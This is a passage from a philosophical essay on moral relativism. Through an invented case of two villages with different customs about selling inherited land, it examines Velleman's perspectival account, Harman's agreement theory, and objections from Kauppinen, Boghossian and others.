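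The rule also has to change before it can produce any permissions. "Follow the customs of your community" requires an heir in Birch to ask her siblings. It requires nothing of an heir in Alder, because the custom there lets her ask or not ask, so she complies either way. To give her a permission, the rule would have to add that people may do whatever their community's customs allow, which is much harder to believe. Having to ask is a small burden on the heir in Birch, and many universalists would agree that she should respect what her siblings have come to expect. But a general permission to do what custom allows would take away other people's grounds for complaint. We would have to dismiss a younger sister's complaint in Alder because such things are usual there, and the complaint of the samurai's victim too, if that practice really was customary.

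### Universal principles with local results

A universal principle can have different results in different places even if it is not about custom. Boghossian calls views "absolutist relativism" if they relativise moral claims to the circumstances of an act instead of to a moral code, and he thinks that some of these claims are true. For example, a driver with no medical emergency of her own ought to stop for a motorist who has broken down at night on an empty road, but she may drive on if she is urgently needed elsewhere and plenty of friendly people are around. Other claims of the same form are plainly false, such as the claim that whether someone may abuse children for fun depends on whether he will get caught.

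For Boghossian, a circumstance is anything that might affect an act's moral status, including which moral codes the people involved endorse. Membership of Alder could also be a circumstance. But the full claim about the motorist is universal, since it implies that any driver ought to stop in one kind of circumstance and may go on in another. The members' reading is universal too, since it implies that anyone who is a member of Alder may sell. Someone who finds universal moral facts mysterious has no reason to find them less mysterious when they are conditional.

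The shared form doesn't prove that the members' reading needs a universal moral rule. "Anyone who belongs to the chess club may borrow its books" is also about everyone in this thin sense, but it is true because the club decided it. But a universalist will say that the club's decision counts only because people everywhere ought to respect what owners decide about their property. To resist this, the relativist has to find something that makes the permission true in Alder without depending on a universal moral rule.

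T. M. Scanlon's theory of morality makes this harder, because it can explain much local variation. Scanlon describes moral thinking as a search for "principles that others, insofar as they too have this aim, could not reasonably reject" (quoted in Everson 2007, *A Unified Moral Terrain?*). According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, he holds that loyalty to this shared way of reasoning is a good that does not vary between societies, although many customs do.

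How people live partly determines which principles they can reasonably reject. If siblings in Birch plan their lives on the understanding that an heir will consult them, they can reasonably reject a principle that lets her upset those plans without asking them. Siblings in Alder who have never counted on being asked, and who received their share in money, have less reason to reject it. Under the same test, the two heirs therefore have different duties. Custom matters because it leads people to expect certain things, whether or not it deserves obedience for its own sake.

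The test can also go against a custom. If younger sisters in Alder lose their homes through such sales, they may have good grounds to reject a principle that allows the sales. If they do, heirs are not permitted to sell without asking, whatever the village believes. A universalist who reasons like this can use the members' reading, explain its normative force and explain how a whole community can be mistaken. She achieves all of the relativist's aims except avoiding a universal moral principle.

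The relativist therefore needs a case in which only the two villages' moralities differ. Suppose siblings in both villages had the same plans and stood to lose the same amount, but people in Birch blame an heir for such a sale and people in Alder do not. If the heirs' duties still differed, the difference would have to come from the moralities themselves.

### Huts and lean-tos

Velleman's argument about where membership can enter such a case relies on complete reasons, which are sets of facts that count for or against an act without further assumptions. In his example from *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, people who need shelter build lean-tos among the Mbuti and huts among the Kikuyu. He rejects two ways a relativist might try to explain the difference.

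She might make membership part of the reason. Needing shelter and being an Mbuti would then be a reason to build a lean-to, while needing shelter and being a Kikuyu would be a reason to build a hut. But the Mbuti could accept both statements. Even in their deliberations, being a homeless Kikuyu would count as a reason to build a hut, although none of them would ever be in that position. The two peoples would recognise the same reasons and differ only in which ones applied to them.

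Or she might put membership into the description of the act. Everyone who needs shelter would then have a reason to do the same thing, which is to build a hut if one is Kikuyu and a lean-to if one is Mbuti. Again, both peoples could agree. A Kikuyu would also have a reason to "build a lean-to if one is Mbuti", which he or she would satisfy without building anything.

Velleman concludes that membership must instead determine which facts count as reasons for which acts. The same fact, that someone needs shelter, has to be a complete reason for an Mbuti to build a lean-to and for a Kikuyu to build a hut. In the valley, the fact that an heir has not asked her brother would have to count decisively against a sale in Birch but not in Alder. "She has not asked him, and she is from Birch" would make membership part of the reason, and someone in Alder could accept that those two facts together count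 against selling. The instruction "Ask if you are from Birch" would make membership part of the act, and heirs in Alder would comply with it without doing anything.

This is a serious problem for the members' reading. Its formula makes membership a condition ("if x is a member of K"), and both villages can accept such a condition as part of one shared morality. The formula may still be true as a summary of who may do what, but it can't explain what it means for an act to be permissible for one community and not for another.

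Velleman's argument doesn't show that the shared morality must contain a rule about custom, or any other particular rule. It relies on his demanding view that relativism requires the reasons themselves to differ between communities, not merely the facts to which common reasons apply. He recognises that it would be unsatisfactory to say that facts count differently in different communities without explaining how. His explanation starts from people's need to make themselves understood by those they live with.

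### Harman's definition and the missing principle

Harman sets a lower standard for what he calls normative moral relativism. His four clauses allow a general principle to explain why a demand binds one person and not another, as long as that principle is not itself a moral demand on both of them. He first defined relativism in terms of ultimate demands, which no further moral demand explains. He gave this up because a relativist could think that every moral demand is explained by a further one, without end.

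When the demand is to ask one's siblings before selling, the heir in Alder appears in the definition only as a person whom the demand does not bind. That gives her only a weak permission, whereas Alder's permission is strong. To include the way people there turn away a brother who complains, we can apply the clauses to the brothers:

1. A brother in Alder is subject to a demand not to obstruct or reproach an heir who sells without asking.
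2. A brother in Birch is not subject to that demand.
3. The brother in Birch is subject to some other moral demands.
4. No moral demand binds both brothers and explains, given their different situations, why only one of them has to keep quiet.

Clause 4 is false if the explanation is either that everyone should follow local custom or that everyone should respect whatever expectations their relatives have reasonably formed. The villages are a case of relativism only if no explanation of this kind is correct.

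One objection is that a shared moral demand must always explain why an act is permissible for one community and not for another. Harman illustrates this with an existentialist who holds that people are subject only to the principles they accept. Yet she seems to assume that everyone is morally required not to be a hypocrite.

Harman's reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance of the non-moral facts, a failure to think something through, or a non-moral mental defect such as irrationality. By accepting a demand, Harman means intending to act on it. The second assumption is that people with none of these failings sometimes accept different demands, and accept no deeper demand that would explain the difference. Harman's example, based on Brandt's study of Hopi ethics, is cruelty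 to animals. Typical middle-class Americans seemed to accept a demand not to cause animals needless suffering. A typical Hopi seemed not to accept such a strong demand, and this did not seem to be due to ignorance or confusion.

Normative relativism follows from these assumptions. The demand to keep quiet binds the brother in Alder because it is rational for him to accept it, given the intentions, beliefs and desires he already has. It isn't rational for the brother in Birch to accept it, because his intentions, beliefs and desires are different. A principle about rationality explains this difference. Harman says that a demand to be rational may bind both brothers, but that this is not a moral demand.

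If that is right, the members' reading does not need a universal moral rule. But many universalists will dispute the second assumption. Followers of Kant think that reason alone can provide moral motives, so no fully rational person could reject the basic demands of morality. Harman calls the philosophical arguments for such conclusions unconvincing, and says that neither philosophy nor psychology has produced a strong case against his assumption. That leaves it as a reasonable hypothesis, but it is hard to test, because one would have to show that the Hopi and the Americans would still differ after each had thought everything through.

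### Agreement in intentions

The first assumption suggests how a community might come into the explanation, since people who live together tend to accept the same demands. Harman had developed this idea in his 1975 article *Moral Relativism Defended*. Its Spanish edition, *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman 2015), argues that morality arises when a group reaches an implicit agreement about its members' relations with one another. In Harman's sense, people have an agreement when each intends to keep to some plan or set of principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. Nobody has to say or sign anything, and a habit can count as an intention.

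Harman limits his relativism to what he calls inner judgments, such as the judgment that someone ought to do something or that it was wrong of her to do it. Judgments that a person is evil or an institution unjust are not inner judgments. Someone who makes an inner judgment implies that the agent has reasons that could motivate her, endorses those reasons, and assumes that the audience does too. Harman imagines a contented employee of a firm of murderers, brought up to respect the firm's "family" and despise everyone else, whose next job is to kill a bank manager. We can call him a criminal and send the police after him. But Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill the manager, because our moral considerations carry no weight with him.

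He represents the moral "ought" as a relation between four things, *Ought(A, D, C, M)*. This means that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and the considerations C, D is the course of action that the best reasons support. Speakers rarely mention M because they assume they share it with the agent and the audience. According to the agreement hypothesis, M consists of intentions to keep to an agreement.

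Harman's main evidence for this hypothesis is that most people regard the duty not to harm others as stronger than the duty to help them. For example, they think a doctor must not cut up one patient to save five others with his organs. This would be puzzling if morality came from sympathy, but it makes sense if morality came from bargaining between people with different amounts of power and wealth. Everyone gains from a strong rule against harm. But the rich and strong would give more than they received under an equally strong rule of mutual aid, so they would hold out for a weaker one. The argument shows at most that bargaining would explain this part of morality well, and Harman presents the bargaining account as a hypothesis he cannot prove.

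The valley's customs could have a similar history. In Birch, where siblings worked the fields together, an heir who ignored them might have had nobody to bring in the harvest. In Alder, siblings had less bargaining power. Alder's permission would then consist partly in its people's shared intention to let heirs sell in peace, on the understanding that others will do the same for them when it is their turn to sell. This shared intention explains the demand on the brother better than an absence of rules could.

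Harman argues that the agreement can bind people without a prior moral rule that everyone should keep agreements. He thinks the opposing view confuses agreement in intentions with a ritual such as shaking hands. Someone who intends to do her part is already motivated to do it, so she needs no further rule to connect the agreement with her reasons. Similarly, he says the principle that agreements made under duress do not bind is part of what we have agreed on, or follows from it.

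The theory also allows a community to be mistaken, because people can misjudge what their agreement implies in a particular case and because the agreement can be incoherent by its own standards. Harman describes a society in which everyone accepts hereditary slavery, including the slaves, while other parts of its moral understanding count against it. A myth that slaves are less than human keeps people from noticing the conflict. Even relative to the existing agreement, he says, it could be true that the owners ought to free their slaves. A reformer can therefore say something true before she has convinced anybody, which was hard to explain on the endorsement reading, but only if the agreement already contains something that supports her. In a second imagined society, whose agreement contains nothing against slavery, Harman would call the institution unjust but would not say that it was wrong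 of the owners to keep slaves. He thinks such a society unlikely, because it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slave or free.

The relativist's original sentence, that selling without asking is permissible for Alder and not for Birch, faces a less obvious difficulty. The members' reading turns it into two plain moral judgments, but on Harman's theory, someone in Alder who does not accept the demand to ask cannot make a full inner judgment that it is wrong of an heir in Birch to sell. In his 1978 paper Harman even accepts the principle that if something is all right for me to do, it can't be wrong for anyone else in my situation to do it. This speaker can still say that the heir in Birch has reasons to ask, given what that heir intends. That is more than a report about Birch's code, because it concerns the heir's own reasons. But the speaker doesn't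 endorse those reasons, so only the judgment about her own village has the full force that the members' reading was meant to give both.

### People who never agreed

An old objection to theories of implicit agreement is that nobody remembers agreeing, and that it is unclear what someone who did not want to agree was supposed to do. Harman replies that people agree for as long as they have the relevant intentions, so there is no particular moment of agreement. Those who lack these intentions are outside the agreement. In extreme cases they are outlaws or enemies, although the agreement may limit what those inside it can do to them.

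This answers the question of when people agreed, but it creates a serious problem. The heir in Birch who is leaving for the city next week does not intend to consult her siblings, and no longer cares that others do. If she has thought it through and has all the facts, the demand to consult them does not apply to her. Her neighbours can call her selfish, but they can't correctly say that it is wrong of her to sell. Yet Birch's prohibition has to bind her if it is to be more than a report of what the neighbours think.

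Harman can reduce the number of such people. Someone who says she no longer cares may still have the habits of a person who does. Or she may accept other things, such as a demand not to take relatives by surprise, that would lead her to accept this one if she thought about it. On his 1978 assumption, she is bound in that case. He also says that people sometimes make inner judgments about their children while pretending the children are already sensitive to the relevant considerations, hoping to make them so. None of this covers an adult who has considered the demand and rejects it.

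She creates a problem for the word "each" in the members' reading. If membership of Birch depends on birth and residence, she is a member, and it is false that each member of Birch is forbidden to sell without asking. If membership depends on sharing the villagers' intentions, she isn't a member, and the claim about Birch holds only because it leaves out everyone who disagrees with it. The younger sisters in Alder, by contrast, go along with the sales out of habit, and since Harman counts habits as intentions, he may have to treat them as parties to an agreement they would never have chosen.

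The relativist could avoid the result about the departing heir by rejecting Harman's view that moral demands must be able to motivate the people they bind. This view, called internalism, is controversial. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many would say that a moral judgment can apply to people whether or not it motivates them, and some relativists, including David Wong, also criticise internalism. Without it, Birch's prohibition could still bind the heir as she prepares to leave. But the relativist would then have to replace Harman's explanation of why it binds her and not an heir in Alder. The relativist might say that the heir grew up in Birch and benefited for years from other people's restraint, so it is only fair that she show some too. This is a good reason, but it would apply equally in Alder, or anywhere else people had benefited from the restraint of others.

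## Permissible as seen from inside the community

With his perspectival reading, Velleman tries to combine the local fact in the endorsement reading with the moral force of the members' reading. He thinks a visitor to Alder and an heir there can know the same fact about the village, but that it guides only the heir, because she grasps it from inside.

### One fact, stated in two ways

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman explains this mostly with the word "wrong". Applied to Alder's permission, his account has four steps:

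1. "Selling without asking is permissible for members of x" does not state a complete fact. It can't be true or false until something settles which community x is.
2. An ethnographer fills the gap by naming the community: "Selling without asking is permissible for the people of Alder." She has now stated a complete fact, but a normatively neutral one, which gives nobody any guidance.
3. Someone in Alder says only, "Selling without asking is permissible." She hasn't left the gap open. Her statement contains an unspoken "for us", and because she lives in Alder, "us" refers to the people there.
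4. She has therefore stated the same fact as the ethnographer. But her statement can guide action, because she left the context to settle which community she was talking about.

Step 4 is surprising because Velleman thinks norms become less useful as they become more explicit, whereas instructions usually become more useful. A fact about what is permissible is complete only if something settles which community it concerns, but a speaker who names the community turns the norm into a report.

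In his own example, the Kikuyu permit the cutting of girls' genitals and the Mbuti do not. When a Kikuyu says that the practice is not wrong and an Mbuti says that it is, both statements may be true, because each is about what is wrong for the speaker's own community. Whether the two speakers still disagree about anything is a separate question. When an Mbuti says "It is wrong", the statement guides action, but "It is wrong for the Mbuti" does not, even though it expresses the same fact.

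Velleman calls the practice "female circumcision" and notes that the proper term is controversial. He chose this one because it is common and fairly neutral, though far from ideal. The choice of term matters to his argument because the ethnographer's sentence has to be neutral, and even the name of the act can imply a judgment of it.

### Perry's shopper and the way to Washington Square

Velleman takes from the philosopher John Perry the idea that one fact can guide a person when grasped in one way and not in another. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) tells how he followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip around the counter. Finally Perry realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he rearranged the sack in his own cart.

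Perry had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. But he changed what he was doing only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". He argues that no other expression can replace "I" in explaining why he changed. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have made him stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry". The same is true of a longer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", because he would still have to believe that he was that philosopher. The description could also be false of him, if he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket but forgotten both, while "I am making a mess" remained true.

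Perry calls such indexicals essential. In another of his examples, two lost campers trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. They might believe exactly the same sentences in the guidebook, so we need words like "here" and "this lake" to describe their disagreement. Perry concludes that we must distinguish sharply between what a person believes and the state she is in when she believes it.

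Velleman applies this to directions. He imagines walking down Fifth Avenue at noon on New Year's Day 2020 and asking someone the way to Washington Square. The answer is "It's straight ahead". Spelled out in full, the answer is that Washington Square is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on that date. The full sentence would help him only if he knew who he was and what time it was, whereas "straight ahead" would help him even if he believed that it was 1920 and that he was the novelist Edith Wharton.

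The relevant fact is still the one about Velleman, and it is irrelevant that the square once lay straight ahead of Wharton. Velleman's informant has to convey the relevant fact without explicitly distinguishing it from the irrelevant one. Velleman later says that the words "straight ahead for someone heading south on Fifth Avenue" give no directions at all, rather than more complete ones.

He even finds the same pattern in "tall", when people use the word to make a decision. If you want to know whether someone is tall so you can choose between flat shoes and heels, hearing that he is tall compared to someone who is five foot eight helps only if you know that you are five foot eight.

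### A reply to the charge of mere description

Boghossian objected that a statement about a code is only a description, because anyone can accept it. Velleman can agree that "Selling without asking is permissible for Alder" is a description, since it names the village, but he denies that relativists have to name the community when they call an act permissible.

Suppose a guidebook to the morals of the valley lists everything each village allows. A woman from Alder and a man from Birch could agree on which of its sentences are true, like Perry's campers. But when they close the book and talk about selling land, she will say that heirs may sell without asking, and he will say that they may not. Neither need be mistaken, unlike in the campers' case. Their agreement about the guidebook doesn't show that they can only describe the villages' rules, because each can also state one of its facts in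 a way that the other cannot.

This also improves on Kusch's answer to Boghossian, in which one sentence had the moral force, another mentioned the village, and the two differed in meaning. Velleman also has two sentences, but both express the same fact about Alder, so the community is part of what is expressed even when nobody mentions it.

Permissions fit the comparison with directions a little awkwardly, because "straight ahead" tells the walker where to go, but Alder's permission doesn't tell the heir to sell. A closer parallel, which is not Velleman's, is telling a walker that the gate on her left is unlocked. She learns something only if she can tell which gate is meant, and she doesn't have to go through it, but she can stop looking for another way round. Similarly, an heir who thinks "we may sell without asking" no longer has to wonder whether she may sell and can consider whether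 she wants to.

### Dreier's speaker relativism

James Dreier had already built a form of relativism on Perry's idea, for a different purpose. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* cites his article *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990), which starts from the thesis that nobody can accept a moral judgment without having a motivating reason. This thesis is called internalism, as is Harman's view about which demands can bind a person, but it concerns what it takes to accept a judgment. Dreier argues that because judgment and motivation are logically connected, what it is to accept a moral claim must explain the connection. He thinks his "speaker relativism" explains it best.

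Dreier (2009) explains the theory, which he calls "indexical relativism", in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*. The meaning of an indexical is a rule that takes us from the context to what the speaker is talking about. The rule for "yesterday" picks out the day before the word is spoken. For "wrong", the rule picks out a property that depends on the speaker's moral outlook, such as being an act she disapproves of, or would disapprove of under ideal conditions.

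Dreier's example is Alastair, a committed utilitarian, who says that it is sometimes permissible to imprison someone we know to be innocent. Alastair is attributing a property to the imprisonment, that of being among the options that produce the most happiness. Someone who is not a utilitarian could agree that it has this property without calling it permissible. According to the theory, the moral quality belongs to the way Alastair thinks and speaks about the property, not to the property itself. Similarly, the fact that it rained on a certain date is the same fact when someone says that it rained "yesterday".

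In a note, Velleman distinguishes his purpose from Dreier's. Dreier wants to show how words like "good" can express the speaker's motives, so that people who agree on the facts can disagree about values. Velleman wants to show how the facts that make reasons guide action can also fail to guide it, as in the ethnographer's report. The two theories also use different standards. Silk (2017) surveys such theories in *Metaethical Contextualism* and lists Dreier among those for whom the speaker's own norms count, and Velleman among those who look to the norms of a larger group.

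The heir who is about to leave Birch shows why this matters, although neither philosopher discusses a case like hers. Suppose she no longer disapproves of selling without asking, and wouldn't however long she thought about it. On Dreier's theory, she speaks truly when she says there is nothing wrong with it, because her own outlook settles what she means by "wrong". Her judgment is still connected with her motivation, but her community no longer affects whether it is true. On Velleman's theory, her statement is about Birch for as long as she belongs to it, so it is false. Her community still makes a difference, but she may find that a truth about what is wrong "for us" no longer motivates her.

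Dreier's remark about moral quality also raises a problem for Velleman, whose comparison with height requires local wrongness to be a kind of moral wrongness. A man's height is physical no matter who reports it, but local wrongness seems to be normative only when someone presents it from inside the community. Velleman accepts something close to this, since he describes a value as an indexical mode of presentation of a fact that is not itself normative. He could add that to be normative is to guide someone, and that guidance always depends on the perspective of the person guided. This would be consistent, but it would make "permissible for Alder" less like "tall for an Mbuti" than his opening comparison suggests.

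### Whether the wording makes the difference

In his 2015 review of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen thinks there is some truth in Velleman's view but doubts that it supports relativism. He has known Finnish people for whom the explicit statement "A Finn doesn't lie" guides action. The statement names the community, as an ethnographer would, yet a Finn who hears it may know exactly what to do.

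Velleman admits that the spelled-out directions to Washington Square would help him if he knew that he was David Velleman and that it was noon. Nearly all Finns know that they are Finnish, and an heir in Alder knows that she lives there. When she reads in the ethnographer's book that heirs in Alder may sell without asking, she can easily infer "we may sell without asking", and then "I may".

A speaker can also merely report a norm without naming its source. In an example from Silk, someone says that Dwayne has to be home by ten, then calls his parents stupid and adds that she would stay out if she were him. She clearly means "according to his parents' rules", though she doesn't say so. People can talk this way about their own community too. An heir in Birch might say, "You can't sell without asking, it's ridiculous." Although she belongs to Birch and doesn't name it, she is complaining about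 the rule rather than letting it guide her.

Kauppinen concludes that the thought matters, not the wording. To follow a norm, a person must somehow derive from it a thought of the form "I ought to do this". Velleman can accept this correction and treat the missing name as a rough sign that the speaker has such a thought.

Some philosophers even deny that action depends on indexical thoughts in this way. Ruth Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that the relations to the world that people must take into account when they act are not, in general, the relations between an indexical and its referent. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claimed in 2013 that the entire topic is an illusion. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes their claim, along with praise for Perry's "devastating" reply. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains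 that there are some, at least in the sense he had in mind in 1979. If the critics are right, Velleman needs another explanation of the contrast between the ethnographer and the member.

*Value and Implicature* (Finlay 2005) offers one possible explanation. On Finlay's view, moral statements are about whether something meets a standard. Speakers usually don't mention the standard, and when they don't, listeners normally infer that they subscribe to it. He compares a parent who tracks down a runaway teenager and says, "Come home." The daughter may dispute that the parent's home is still hers, but the parent talks as if it were, and in this way demands that she return. Alder's neighbours may be doing something similar when they tell the brother that the land was the heir's to sell. By not adding "according to our customs", they show that they hold to those customs and expect him to do so too.

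This explains conversations well, and it explains why an ethnographer names the village, since she doesn't want her readers to think she is taking sides. It is less helpful with an heir who privately wonders whether she may sell, because she isn't implying anything to anyone. Velleman's theory also applies to thought, so it covers her. But if Finlay is right about the neighbours, their words have force because they subscribe to Alder's standard, and leaving the village unnamed only reveals that they do. Perhaps the heir's thought guides her because she subscribes to that standard too.

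### Finding out where one stands

Perry's examples all concern people who already want something. A professor wants to be on time for a meeting, and sits in his office until he realises that it starts now. A man who wrote a hiking guide wants to get out of the wilderness, and sets off once he recognises the lake beside him. Velleman's walker wants to reach Washington Square, but "straight ahead" would give him no reason to walk on if he would rather go back to his hotel. In each case, the indexical belief connects the person's aim with his situation, but it doesn't supply the aim. If moral guidance works the same way, then "wrong for us" can guide only people who already have a suitable aim or are moved by something else.

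An invented case shows another difference between moral perspectives and places. The boundary between Alder and Birch follows an old stream, and a surveyor discovers that a family who always thought they lived in Alder live on the Birch side. The family are much more likely to carry on as before than to begin consulting one another before they sell. If moral perspectives were like places, their discovery would be similar to the lost hiker's, and they would realise that selling without asking is wrong for them.

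Velleman would reply that the family have not changed communities, because he defines a community as people who regularly interact, and the family still deal with their old neighbours. This seems right, but it makes Perry's examples a less suitable model. Perry's shopper doesn't know that he is the man he is looking for, whereas the ethnographer knows that she isn't from Alder, and the heir knows that she is. The ethnographer doesn't take part in the village's life, and being able to say "us" truly is only one consequence of taking part.

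### Norms for us and norms for everyone

Kauppinen's more serious objection is that "I ought" thoughts do not have to come from norms that are relative to "us". An heir in Birch could reach the same thought in two ways:

- People in Birch ought to ask before they sell. I am one of them. So I ought to ask.
- Everyone ought to ask before they sell. So I ought to ask.

Both arguments end with an indexical thought that can guide her, but only one starts with a local norm, so a universalist can accept everything Perry says about the word "I". Kauppinen adds that people may regard some considerations as reasons for themselves because they regard them as reasons for anyone.

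Velleman holds not only that guidance involves the word "I" but that it is necessarily relative to a perspective, so that reasons independent of any perspective are as impossible as directions that don't depend on where one is. He thinks it is nonsense to ask for the correct directions to Washington Square "perspectives aside". But the square is in one place, and walkers who need different directions can all use the same map once they have found themselves on it. A universalist could say that moral principles are like the map, and that only their application varies with a person's position. Kauppinen doesn't give this reply, but it supports his conclusion that relativism doesn't follow from the fact that guidance is perspectival. To rule out the reply, Velleman would have to show that there are no such universal principles. His observation that nobody has ever shown a set of norms to be universally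 valid gives some support to that, but it has nothing to do with indexicals.

Kauppinen also has an argument about what people think. He points out that it would be odd to say, "Torture is wrong, but it's not wrong for ISIS to torture," because the second half contradicts the first. If "wrong" meant "wrong for us", the two halves would be consistent, as they are in "The square is straight ahead for me, but not for you." He concludes that, rightly or wrongly, he thinks of torture as wrong for everyone.

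The words "rightly or wrongly" allow the relativist to reply that people do think of torture as wrong for everyone, but that they are mistaken and should learn to think of it as wrong for us. Boghossian understands relativism as a reform of this kind. Velleman, however, claims that we should already interpret a member's statement as containing an implicit "for us". If he gave up this claim, he would have to explain why people who had been moved by the thought that torture is wrong for everyone would still be moved by the thought that it is wrong for us.

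It is less clear that ordinary moral thoughts must be about everyone, or about anyone's norms at all. In another of Silk's examples, someone says that his baby brother Gabriel knows he shouldn't put his fingers into an electrical outlet. This seems true, even though a baby has no beliefs about anyone's normative views. Silk uses the example against theories that treat moral beliefs as beliefs about norms. Velleman could answer that a walker can also follow "straight ahead" without thinking about whose perspective the direction depends on. This might explain Gabriel's case but not Kauppinen's, because people who condemn torture usually think it is wrong for other communities too.

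The argument from retraction is weaker when the act is less terrible. "Selling without asking is wrong, but it's not wrong for people in Alder" sounds more like a clarification than a change of mind. Somebody who says this in Birch may never have thought the rule applied to everyone. But she doesn't have to be a relativist to say it. A follower of Scanlon could say it too, since siblings in the two villages expect different things of an heir.

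### The rules of a club

If indexicality gave norms their moral force, every norm that people can state in terms of "us" would have moral force. We can test this with the rules of a club. This test goes beyond Kauppinen's objections but uses only the steps of Velleman's account.

Suppose the chess club in Alder lets its members borrow books but forbids them to lend these to others. The sentence "Lending the books is not allowed for members of x" is incomplete until we specify which club x is. A visiting journalist who writes that lending the books is not allowed for members of Alder's chess club reports a neutral fact. When a friend asks a member to lend him a club book she has just finished, she says, "Sorry, that's not allowed." She means that it isn't allowed for us, and because she sees it that way, she returns the book to the club.

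Her statement therefore differs from the journalist's just as a villager's differs from an ethnographer's. But if she had lent her friend the book, she would have broken a club rule and might have done nothing morally wrong. (If she had promised to keep the rules, lending it might have been wrong, but the promise would explain why.) Similarly, the permission "We may borrow three books at a time" guides a member standing at the shelf, but nobody would call it a moral permission. An indexical mode of presentation is therefore not enough to make a local rule a moral one.

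The relativist could say that a norm is moral because of the kind of standard it belongs to. Finlay thinks that a judgment is moral only if the standard behind it is, but admits that he can't give a satisfactory account of what makes a standard moral. Part of his answer is that society demands that people subscribe to moral standards as well as conform to them. The philosopher David Copp, whose theory Finlay discusses, distinguishes moral standards by their social function. Both suggestions help to separate Birch's prohibition from the rules of the chess club, which probably doesn't require members to agree with the lending rule as long as they follow it. But an ethnographer could report both the demand and the function without feeling bound by either, and neither depends on the word "us".

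So indexicality explains how an ethnographer and an heir can know the same fact about Alder although only the heir finds guidance in it. This is enough to show that a claim can be relative to a community without being merely descriptive. But indexicality does not explain why an heir in Birch who thinks "that's wrong for us" has a reason to comply, or why that reason should be moral. Velleman does not expect it to, and looks for the force of reasons in people's drive to live with others and be understood by them. To succeed, he has to show that something in this drive binds the heir in Birch more strongly than a club's rules bind its members, without relying on a moral rule that would also bind the heir in Alder.

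## Where a community's perspective gets its force

An heir in Birch who thinks "that's wrong for us" still needs a reason to comply. In the second half of his account, Velleman tries to explain where such reasons come from. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* assumes that morality binds people by giving them complete and compelling reasons to act or to hold attitudes such as admiration, so he has to explain how the same facts can be a compelling reason in Birch but not in Alder.

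Velleman thinks reasons must bear the same relation to actions in both villages, yet that relation must give different results in each. If Birch had its own method of reasoning, that method would be one more local custom, and the heir could ask why she should follow it. Velleman models the relation on weight.

### Reasons and rocks

Rocks are heavy, which means that they tend to accelerate downwards. "Downwards" is an indexical, so rocks dropped in Spain and New Zealand both fall down even though they move in nearly opposite directions. An astronaut in outer space who said "rocks are heavy" would be saying something false, because no direction there counts as down, and the same force explains all three cases.

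Velleman suggests that considerations get their weight as reasons in a similar way. He calls this force normativity and describes the direction in which it guides people as "to be adopted", since people can adopt attitudes as well as actions. It is true for everybody that rocks accelerate towards the Earth, but knowing this helps someone decide whether to let go of a rock only if she also knows she is on Earth. "Rocks fall" helps her more, and feeling the rock's weight in her hand guides her most directly. Similarly, an ethnographer can report that in Birch, not having asked one's brother weighs against a sale, and a neighbour can tell the heir that it weighs against the sale. But the heir feels its weight most directly when she thinks about her brother, who doesn't know about the sale yet.

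The rock is a better comparison than the directions to Washington Square, because it weighs on a person's hand even if they don't want it to, whereas directions guide only a walker who wants to get there.

The comparison also reverses an order of explanation. Down is whichever direction gravity pulls, not an independent direction in which gravity happens to pull. Velleman, in *Morality Here and There*, uses the same idea to distinguish two views of morality. An objectivist thinks that people are forbidden to lie because lying is wrong, while a perspectivalist thinks that lying is wrong because it is forbidden from each person's perspective. Velleman is a perspectivalist, so on his view reasons don't have to point towards an independent fact about what ought to be done.

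This leaves open what corresponds to gravity and to the Earth. Velleman calls his answer "speculative sociology" and says readers may treat it as only one way of filling in his outline. Objections to the sociology therefore needn't refute the outline. But without some sociology of this kind, the outline doesn't explain why anyone in Birch should ask before selling.

### From living together to shared ways of feeling

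According to Velleman, human beings have a practical need and a psychological drive to live with other people and deal with them personally, rather than just live near them. He calls this a drive rather than a desire because it has no definite object. One could equally describe it as a drive to connect with others or to be a person among other persons.

To deal with each other in this way, people have to make sense of what others do and feel, and others have to be able to make sense of them. Velleman compares ordinary encounters to the Turing test, which tests whether a computer can convince someone at the other end of a line that it is a person. Others may dismiss people who fail the everyday version as ill or too weird to bother with.

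They also have to interpret each other quickly. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter must assume that other people mostly believe what the interpreter thinks is true and want what the interpreter thinks is good. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Velleman adds a counterpart, generosity. Since other people will assume that you believe and want roughly what they do, you should make that assumption true. If everyone is both charitable and generous, their attitudes converge.

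As a result, people have to be ordinary, as the sociologist Harvey Sacks put it, although not completely. An unusual sense of humour is fine as long as others can recognise it as a sense of humour, but a tendency to laugh at manhole covers doesn't qualify. Someone can also have a serious interest in bottle caps, partly because other people rarely need to interpret a hobby on the spot.

Communities can vary more in the feelings they converge on than in the beliefs, because the facts largely determine which beliefs people converge on. Others need to be able to tell that you are angry without asking, so there have to be things that are generally known to make people angry, and your anger has to follow roughly the same pattern. Selling family land could be one of these things in Birch and not in Alder. A brother in Birch who shrugged at a sale would then puzzle his neighbours as much as a brother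 in Alder who flew into a rage. People's mores are what they converge on in this way, and Velleman holds that these mores determine what counts as a reason for what.

*Morality Here and There* gives an example of how a community's ways of doing things fit together. A Sherpa court had a man flogged on suspicion of murder, and later had him and his accuser flogged together, but neither changed his story. The prime minister recommended throwing dice. The accused man won two throws out of three, so the court declared him innocent and the accuser gave him a token gift. According to the ethnographers Velleman quotes, the Sherpas mainly want a trial to produce a story that both sides can accept, because they will have to go on living next to each other. They avoid discussing people's motives, and they rely more on shame, which a settlement can remove, than on guilt, which lasts. Given this way of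 life, the fact that neither man would give in was a reason to throw dice, whereas in a court trying to establish the truth it would have been a reason to look for more evidence.

### Scholars in Greenwich Village

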